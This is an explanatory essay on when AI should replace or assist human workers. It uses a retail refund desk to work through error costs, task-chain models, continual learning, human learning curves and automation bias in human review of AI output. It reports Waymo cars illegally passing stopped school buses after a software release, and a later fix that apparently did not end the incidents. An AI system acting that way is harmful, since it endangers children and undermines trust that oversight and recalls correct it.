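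Suppose the refund desk adds an AI check that costs 30 cents per refund, including the time staff spend on its flags, and raises the share of staff errors caught from 50% to 80%. Each refund then costs $4.38 + 0.004L, where L is the cost of a missed error. This is cheaper than the AI tool with a good human check once L exceeds about $515. So when errors are very expensive, it can be worth paying for both people and AI, with people doing the work and AI checking it.

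Another common plan is to automate the easy cases and leave the rest to staff. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining ones cost more than average. At a refund desk, they usually do. If 80% of refunds are simple and cost staff $2 each, and 20% are disputes that cost $12 each, the average is $4. A tool that takes over all the simple refunds handles 80% of the cases but removes only 40% of the staff cost. A retailer that budgeted for an 80% saving would have too few people to handle the disputes.

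### Errors across a chain of steps

An AI agent handles a refund in several steps, each of which can fail. If there are three steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all three succeed about 97% of the time, which gives the 3% error rate in the example.

Small error rates add up in longer jobs, as they do in large spreadsheets. If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time, assuming slips are independent and any one of them spoils the result. If the worker notices and fixes nine slips in ten before moving on, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time.

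Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% at every step would have the same effect, so an employer can choose either a more accurate worker or one that is better at catching its own mistakes. The calculation applies to people too. A bookkeeper who made a mistake at one step in a hundred and never checked the work would also fail at most long jobs.

If slips cluster in a few confusing jobs, the overall success rate will be higher than 37%. Some slips are harmless, such as a misspelling in an internal note. The calculation is most accurate for work in which each step depends on the one before, such as a series of linked spreadsheet formulas.

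The employer also has to decide when to check the work. Checking after every step finds a slip immediately but takes about a hundred checks. Checking only the finished job means discarding all of it when it fails, but at a 37% success rate the worker needs an average of 2.7 attempts, and so only 2.7 checks. Checking at the end is far cheaper if attempts cost almost nothing and the final check catches every error. Neither condition holds for a refund agent whose last step is to send the money, so its work has to be checked before the payment.

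### Three models of a whole job

Economists have recently built models of how AI changes a job made up of many tasks. Three of these models treat errors very differently and lead to different advice.

#### Qualities that multiply

The economists Gans and Goldfarb assume in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the rest. The title refers to a similar theory of production that Michael Kremer named in 1993 after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task gives the worker more time for the others. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend longer understanding what the client wants.

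The setup, as explained by aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is simple. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. A machine then takes over k tasks and does each with quality θ:

output before = (a × h ÷ n)^n

output after = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

If an employer automates one of a worker's five tasks, the worker can spend a quarter more time on each of the other four. Their combined quality rises by a factor of 1.25^4, or 2.44. Output therefore increases as long as the machine does its task at least 41% as well as the worker did. On this model, an employer could gain a great deal from a machine that is clearly worse than a person.

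This generous result depends on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. If quality means the chance of getting a task right, it can't exceed 100%. A clerk who gets each of five tasks right 99% of the time gets the whole job right about 95% of the time. If a machine took over one task and the extra time made the clerk perfect at the other four, the machine would still have to be right more than 95% of the time to improve the result. Freed time helps most when people now rush the work, or when there is always room to do better, as in the lawyer's case.

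Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes how much an employer gains from automating the others, so firms may have to automate several tasks together even when the technology improves smoothly. They also conclude that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. These are mathematical results and need evidence from real workplaces. aleximas points to medicine, where regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology and 66% of doctors use some AI tool, mostly for notes and diagnostic support, without being replaced. The model could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that hospitals fear lawsuits or that the tools aren't good enough.

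aleximas also makes a point that affects the refund calculation. An employer saves a wage only when it automates enough of a job to do without the worker. If the refund clerk also answers the phone, taking away refunds doesn't save $4.00 each time, because the retailer still has to pay someone to sit by the phone. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs that consist of only a few tasks, such as long-distance driving.

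#### One check for many steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, start from the saving described above, in which one final check covers a whole chain of AI steps. Economists usually expect each step to go to whoever does it more cheaply, a principle called comparative advantage. A shared check can overturn that principle. Their example has three steps, with times that could be minutes:

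| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The times in the last column are longer than those in the third because the worker has to try again whenever the AI fails. If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, each attempt takes 4 minutes of human time. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so it needs 3.9 attempts and 15.6 minutes on average. The firm should give AI even the second step, at which it fails 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do it would take more time than retrying after the extra failures.

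This conclusion depends on the check catching every failure. The chain fails nearly three times in four, so if it is retried until something passes and the check catches only 90% of failures, about 22% of the accepted work is wrong. Even a check that catches 99% leaves nearly 3% wrong. Using AI only for the third step, with the 90% check, would leave about 1% of that step's accepted results wrong. The model also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking one step, and that failed attempts do no damage. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program with thorough automatic tests, but much less so for a report whose conclusion looks plausible even if the data are wrong.

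A related prediction is that AI is more useful when the steps it can do are next to each other. If a single step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes per attempt with an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, doing it by hand is slightly quicker on average. Two such steps in a row take 16 minutes by hand but about 12 with AI, because one check covers both.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on which work tasks people give to Claude. In American occupations, the average unbroken run of AI tasks was 1.45 steps, longer than in any of the random arrangements they generated for comparison. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, they found that a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was. Another language model had put the occupations' tasks in order, but the runs were also longer than chance in business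 processes that practitioners had ordered.

The evidence that scattered tasks discourage the use of AI is weaker, because the pattern appeared in the business processes but not in the occupations. All these results are associations, and people may use AI for neighbouring tasks for other reasons, such as the tasks using the same documents. The results also show only where people use AI, not whether the chains save money after paying for the errors that get through.

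#### Accuracy that gets steadily more expensive

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how much accuracy an employer should buy. They assume that each improvement costs more than the last, while the labour it saves grows more slowly. An employer should then stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than it saves, and leave the rest of the work to people.

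In their experiments with image recognition, a small system could save 80% of the human labour on a simple choice between two categories. Raising this to 91% took four times as much data and a hundred times as much training computation. With 500 categories, the same increase in data and computation raised the saving from 35% to 75%, so spending more was much more worthwhile on the harder task.

To apply this to the economy, the researchers surveyed 3,778 people about visual tasks such as inspecting luggage, and assumed that AI could make no more mistakes than respondents estimated workers make. If each firm had to develop its own system, partial automation would be worthwhile for 8.4% of the pay for this work and full automation for 2.4%. The other 89.2% would not be worth automating, mainly because most firms are too small to recover the fixed cost.

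If one system serves the whole economy, however, full automation becomes the cheapest choice for work that accounts for 95.8% of the pay. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their figures support that only while firms can't share the cost of development. A retailer that rents a general-purpose model already shares most of that cost. The 95.8% is an upper limit because it assumes that a single system can do the same task everywhere, and shops' refund policies and records differ. The retailer would still have to pay to adapt the tool, test it and connect it to its own records.

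The estimates cover only visual work, and the survey dates from late 2023. Li and colleagues also assume that the time people need falls in proportion to the uncertainty that AI removes, which they support with experiments on how long people take to choose between options or read a word. This assumption is doubtful because a worker who takes over a half-finished dispute may have to start again, however certain the AI was about the easy parts.

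The model also includes neither a benefit for being more accurate than people nor a cost for each error. At the refund desk, the cost of an error largely determines how much accuracy is worth paying for. Cutting the unchecked tool's error rate from 3% to 1% would save the retailer 34 cents per refund if a missed error costs $20, and about $16 if it costs $1,000.

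## Feedback and correction: whether people learn from mistakes as AI does not

The refund desk calculations treated error rates as fixed. But a new clerk will probably make fewer mistakes after a few months, which can be a reason to keep staff even where a tool does better on the first day. The second argument for keeping people relies on this improvement.

"Correction" covers three abilities, and a worker can have one without the others. The first is catching a slip, as when a clerk types $400 instead of $40 and deletes the extra zero before paying. The second is redoing a case, as when a clerk refuses a refund but pays it after a supervisor says the shop owed it. The third is improving, which requires getting later cases of the same sort right without a reminder.

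Catching slips matters most in long jobs, where uncorrected ones add up. Language models used to be bad at catching their own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same errors in a user's message and in the model's own half-written answer. On average, the 14 models he tested missed 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" removed about 89% of these failures, so the models mostly had the ability but didn't use it. Developers now train leading models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often go back and change a step.

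Models can also redo a case when someone tells them what was wrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described in June 2025 how he wrote essays with one. Its first few suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style. It lacked continual learning, which is the ability to make lasting improvements from experience on the job without being retrained by the developer.

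### Patel's argument

Patel's June essay was called *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, quotes his description of the missing ability as a "huge huge problem". Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took the argument further. In premise form, the two essays argue:

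1. Most jobs consist of many small tasks that depend on knowledge of one company, and these tasks change from day to day.
2. Training a model in advance for each of these tasks would cost more than it is worth.
3. Employees learn the tasks by doing them, because they build up context and work out why they failed.
4. A model keeps the abilities it came with, however long it does the job.
5. So a model can't take over most whole jobs, even if it starts out better than the average employee at many of the tasks.

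Patel's example for premise 2 comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel agreed but thought it would be a waste of effort, because the model would learn how macrophages look on slides prepared by one laboratory's method, and the biologist's next small task would need another model.

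The same problem comes up at the refund desk. Suppose a retailer spends $20,000 training a model to handle gift cards, and the model goes from getting every gift-card refund wrong to getting every one right. At the earlier figures, with a missed error costing $20, each correction saves about $17. If two such refunds arrive a week, the training takes about eleven years to pay for itself, whereas a supervisor can explain gift cards to a clerk in five minutes.

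But this conclusion applies to whole jobs, and an employer may want to automate only one task. For example, refunds for unopened items follow the same policy every week, so a tool that handles them well on the first day would gain little from further learning.

### Notes, extra training and copies

New training changes a language model's internal numbers, called weights, and can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer explains that developers therefore freeze the weights before releasing a model, and that this also protects the model, because one that learned from every conversation would learn from malicious users too. For example, customers would soon find out how to train a refund tool to approve more refunds. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that if a model keeps changing after release, earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

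The easiest way to work around fixed weights is to write the lesson down and have the model read it before each case. Patel doubts that this can replace practice. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way. A model has some advantages over those students, since it can read very long notes and try the same passage again from the same starting point. By early 2026, several companies offered models that could take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) at once, and two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels.

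Notes work very well when someone can state the lesson. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes from one problem to the next without changing their weights. One task was to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 10% of the time at first. Its success rate rose to 99% after it found a short program that solves such puzzles, saved it in its notes and reused it. A rule about gift cards can also be stated, so a tool could apply it correctly from the next refund onwards. But, as in Polanyi's paradox, a receptionist who recognises distress in a caller's voice may not be able to write down how.

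Notes also lose information. Patel complained that a coding tool sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. An engineer can prevent this by writing the reason next to the code, but has to know in advance which reasons will matter.

Another reply is to train the model for a trade or a company. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. According to Transformer, each set takes only as much memory as a short phone video. The method works for small changes but not for large new skills. It also makes only the training cheaper. Someone still has to collect the examples and check the result, which is much of the work Patel objected to in the macrophage case.

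That objection is much weaker when many employers share the cost. If 1,000 shops have the same gift-card rule, the $20,000 comes to $20 each, and the training pays for itself with each shop's second gift-card refund. Patel himself expects AI to have a huge advantage once it can learn on the job, because copies could pool what they had learned. He relays the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the millionth copy of a consultant will rarely see something important that all the others missed. Pooling also doesn't help with knowledge that applies to only one shop.

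### What AI could do by late 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In December 2025, Patel thought AI companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

Google had already published a design called Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly with new information while others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Transformer reports that the test model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's leading model at the time, and the tests didn't measure whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made the model "forget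 a little bit less". The computer scientist Rich Sutton is more hopeful, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on a Sequoia Capital podcast page about the laboratory he founded with Khurram Javed.

Measurements of leading models in 2026 show enormous progress, but mostly on well-defined tasks. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects several. The AI evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. An AI system also solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. These figures measure what models can do when they start a task, not whether a model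 does a job better in its sixth month than in its first.

In that November essay, Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers that lacked a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a machine that had it. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in mathematics, and came to think AI research is similar because researchers can check quickly whether a change makes a model better. An AI system good only at such research could then help build one that learns the way people do.

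In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still held that missing learning abilities make the models on sale less productive. He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. So he still accepts premise 4 for current models, but no longer expects it to stay true for long.

Cindy Wu objects to his forecast, arguing that choosing the right measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replies that AI research has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A retailer has no equally good measure of how well someone handled the case of the parcel that came too late for a funeral.

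Premise 4 is also about a model, but an employer usually rents a product whose supplier replaces the model inside it. Judging by the Remote Labor Index, AI agents have recently improved faster than any freelancer could. Still, if a tool keeps misreading one odd clause in a retailer's policy, several new models could arrive without fixing that mistake.

### When experience makes people better

Patel's third premise is that employees learn from their failures. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, began with opposite views of experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such learning is likely under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can observe are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback.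 Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares do not, because the price already reflects most of what the signs show.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from bad feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. He grew more confident every year because his predictions kept coming true.

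Studies of experience in medicine fit these conditions fairly well. Andrew Vickers and colleagues, in *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy* (2007), followed 7,765 patients of 72 surgeons. The estimated chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% for those whose surgeon had done 250. Surgeons find out late whether a cancer has returned, but they can see much of what they are doing during the operation.

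Clinicians get much weaker feedback on their judgments about mental health, since they may never hear how things turned out. Paul Spengler, Michael White and colleagues combined 75 studies of such judgments in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2009) and found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a more experienced clinician picked at random would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time.

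People with long experience sometimes do worse work than those with less. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and care in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (2005). In 32 evaluations, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure. Only two found a simple rise in performance with experience, on some or all measures. Many of the evaluations tested whether doctors followed current guidelines, so the older doctors may have failed to keep up rather than become less skilful. But keeping up is also learning that people are supposed to do on the job.

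A refund clerk gets feedback on only some errors. If the clerk refuses an honest claim, the customer may complain the same afternoon, but a customer who receives too much money will probably keep quiet. After a year, the clerk may have learned to avoid complaints by paying doubtful claims. A supervisor could correct this bias by checking a random sample of paid refunds each week, and the same sample would help a supplier train an AI tool.

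Staff tend to improve where a task has regular rules and prompt, clear results. Developers need the same conditions to train a model, so the next version of the tool can improve too. This weakens the contrast between people and AI, but people still have the advantage of being able to learn from very few examples, such as one conversation with a supervisor about gift cards.

### When staff leave

Employees also take much of what they learned with them when they leave. Suppose a new clerk gets 6% of refunds wrong in the first month and cuts that rate by a fifth every month, while a tool stays at 3%. The clerk becomes more accurate than the tool in the fifth month, but the clerk's total errors fall below the tool's only in the ninth. The clerk's average error rate is 1.2% over two years, 2.3% over one year and 3.7% over six months. A retailer with high turnover would therefore pay for learning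 that mostly benefits the clerks' next employers.

The loss depends partly on how much of the job the employer has written down. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman studied four years of data from the stores of an American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but not at stores that closely followed set procedures. Such procedures help new staff for the same reason that notes help a model, and they have the same limits. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), Guy David and Tanguy Brachet studied ambulance crews, whose work is harder to write down, and found that staff turnover accounted for about twice as much lost performance as individuals' skills fading from lack of practice.

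A company can lose what an employee has learned when that employee resigns, but it keeps an AI tool's notes. If the supplier retires the model that uses those notes, the company has to check whether the next model follows them equally well.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars are a real-world test of whether one correction can reach every copy. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers, but in autumn 2025 some stopped for such buses and then drove on. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, about a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car "was still in the road".

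NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

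The first known case of a Waymo car improperly passing a school bus happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers noticed an increase in such events and found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars, finishing 56 days after the first known case. When a human driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus, nobody else's driving changes, which is a strong argument for being able to correct a whole fleet at once. But a single software release had also put the fault in every car, including those that had previously waited properly.

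Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December, after the fix was in place. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. TechCrunch's *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* reports that Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

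The Austin district already had evidence that the problem was continuing. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes a 1 December video of a Waymo car passing a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened a new investigation of 2,895 Waymo cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA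 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that opening an investigation is not a finding that the fix failed.

The regulator's statement shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If incidents fell from ten a month to three, there would have been 20 in the two months before the fix and 21 in the first seven school months after it. Most would have come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by 70%. The statement would also be true if the fix had achieved nothing. The monthly figures would settle this, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

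People illegally pass school buses too. According to School Transportation News, the Austin district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year. After it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 and began sending out citations, the number fell by roughly 30% to 40%, to a little over 7,000. Feedback changed human driving as well, but most of the illegal passes continued.

In January 2026, a school official told the Austin television station KXAN that 98% of drivers who receive one citation never receive another, and concluded that people learn from citations while Waymo's software does not. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most drivers with one citation would avoid a second even if they learned nothing. Austin has about a million residents and 7,000 illegal school bus passes a year, or about one for every 140 people. Waymo's software drives all the company's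 cars in the city and encounters school buses all day, so it has more chances to repeat a mistake than any one driver. A fair comparison would measure how often people and Waymo's cars illegally pass the stopped school buses they encounter, before and after each gets feedback.

A later incident also shows why fixing the software may not be enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting.

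## Whether people catch the errors AI makes

If AI makes fewer mistakes but people are better at noticing and repairing them, the two arguments from error seem to support the same compromise, in which AI does the work and a person checks it. This arrangement keeps someone responsible for the result, and some laws require it. But it works only if the person catches the AI's errors. At the refund desk, the checker had to catch at least two-thirds of the tool's errors to make the checked tool cheaper than staff at every possible cost per error.

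### Two chances to get it right

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the arithmetic that makes the compromise look safe. Suppose a researcher spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI system spots 60%. The AI would fail a safety test that sets the bar at 70%, but a hazard escapes the pair only if both miss it:

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The researcher and the AI together miss 8% of hazards, while the researcher alone misses 20%. Even a tired researcher who spots only half the hazards would miss 15% with help from an AI that spots 70%.

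Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the errors are independent. If r is the correlation between the researcher's misses and the AI's, the pair misses:

0.08 + 0.196 × r

With r at 0.3, that comes to about 14%.

The arithmetic also assumes that the pair settles every disagreement correctly. That is fairly reasonable for hazards, because one warning is enough to make someone look again, and Radpour treats a false alarm as a minor nuisance. At a refund desk, a false alarm can mean refusing an honest customer. Suppose a clerk is right about 80% of refunds and a tool about 60%, with independent errors:

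| Clerk | Tool | Share of refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% |
| Right | Wrong | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | 12% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% |

The clerk and the tool disagree on 44% of refunds. If the clerk always recognises whose answer is right, the pair gets 92% of refunds right. If the clerk picks between the answers at random, the pair gets 70% right, which is worse than the clerk working alone. The clerk has to settle about 73% of the disagreements correctly just to match the 80% they would get right by ignoring the tool.

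Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran experiments that allow a rough test of whether people catch AI's errors. People working alone solved 24.6% of a set of hard visual puzzles. Others saw an AI's answers, and the researchers had chosen the puzzles so that the AI was right on 60%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and they always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it, people with AI would have solved about 70%. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they were shown, so at best they matched the AI. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer between 16% and 38% of the time.

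People did better on logic questions from a law-school admission test. A group that read the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 60% for the AI alone, but corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors. Each group had only 20 people. Nobody answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done by themselves.

### Following a wrong answer

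A checker usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, so the checker's errors are unlikely to be independent of the AI's. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

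| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of errors that radiologists caught, and even the very experienced ones caught fewer than half. The comparison is between good and bad suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the suggestions were simulated.

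*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people's performance with and without a real AI product. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases when readers used the AI.

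Automation bias may not explain the whole fall. The set also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked as suspicious, and readers cleared 21% of these without AI and 39% with it. So readers raised fewer alarms the second time on both kinds of case. Some of the change could come from seeing the cases again, which the study can't rule out because no group read them twice without AI. The AI's scores may also have reassured people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI's marks scored at most 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised an alarm without the AI, and two did with it.

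Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. An expert can check a false alarm by looking at the spot the AI marked. To catch an omission, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. A supervisor has the same difficulty with a refund summary that leaves out the customer's phone call.

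Nursing students and nurses also did badly when the AI was wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patients' records and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would need emergency care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most misleading ones reduced it by more than 100%. A drop of more than 100% makes sense only if the score can go below zero, as it would if participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

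The nurses could have caught the error from the vital signs and laboratory results they saw, and in some cases the AI's notes on the data contradicted its own prediction. But the notes made little difference next to a solid red bar showing the prediction. In the logic experiment, explanations did help people find errors. One difference is that a reader can find the faulty step in a logical argument by checking each one, but a nurse who reads a note about a patient's blood pressure must still judge how much the reading matters.

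### Discounting a right answer

Employers can't solve the problem just by telling checkers to trust AI less. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance that patients had various chest diseases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

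The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but their accuracy improved only when its predictions were very confident and fell when they were uncertain. The radiologists still had something useful to add, because clinical history, which the AI didn't have, made them more accurate.

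Newer systems have overtaken the AI image classifier in this experiment, but the radiologists' difficulty was in combining its opinion with their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. In another experiment, which Moehring describes in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mostly because they overrated their own information.

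People followed bad suggestions in some experiments and resisted good ones in others. Their average level of trust in AI matters less than whether they trust it in the right cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

AI estimates sometimes made radiologists perform worse because radiologists treated the estimates as separate evidence, even though the AI was looking at the same X-ray they were. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who only underweights good advice still gains from it.

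Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 1. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI takes the same shadow into account, but it also detects a faint texture that the radiologist can't see. The texture halves the odds, so the AI reports 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

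The AI has used all the evidence, so 60% is correct. But a radiologist who treats the report as a second, independent sign of pneumonia multiplies the odds:

3 × 1.5 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are about 82%. The radiologist's estimate of 75% was already too high, and the AI's help made it worse, even though the AI was right. In this case the AI alone is more accurate than the radiologist alone, who is more accurate than the two together. The example also fits the finding that uncertain estimates do the most harm. A report of 60% sounds like mild support for pneumonia, but it should make the radiologist less sure.

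*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if people keep making this mistake. The outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If there is little overlap, AI helps even an imperfect user, until it becomes so good that the person's involvement makes the results worse. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI lowers people's performance and a stronger one improves it. With a large overlap, a person assisted by AI is never the best choice, so an employer should go straight from people working alone to AI working alone.

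In their model, AI alone eventually performs best at any level of overlap if AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better. The second condition is less likely to hold. Moehring suggests training people to combine estimates, or building AI that focuses on what the user hasn't already seen. Unless people can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. At the refund desk, this would mean letting the tool settle the cases it handles well and sending the others to a clerk without its recommendation.

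### Comparing pairs with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it.

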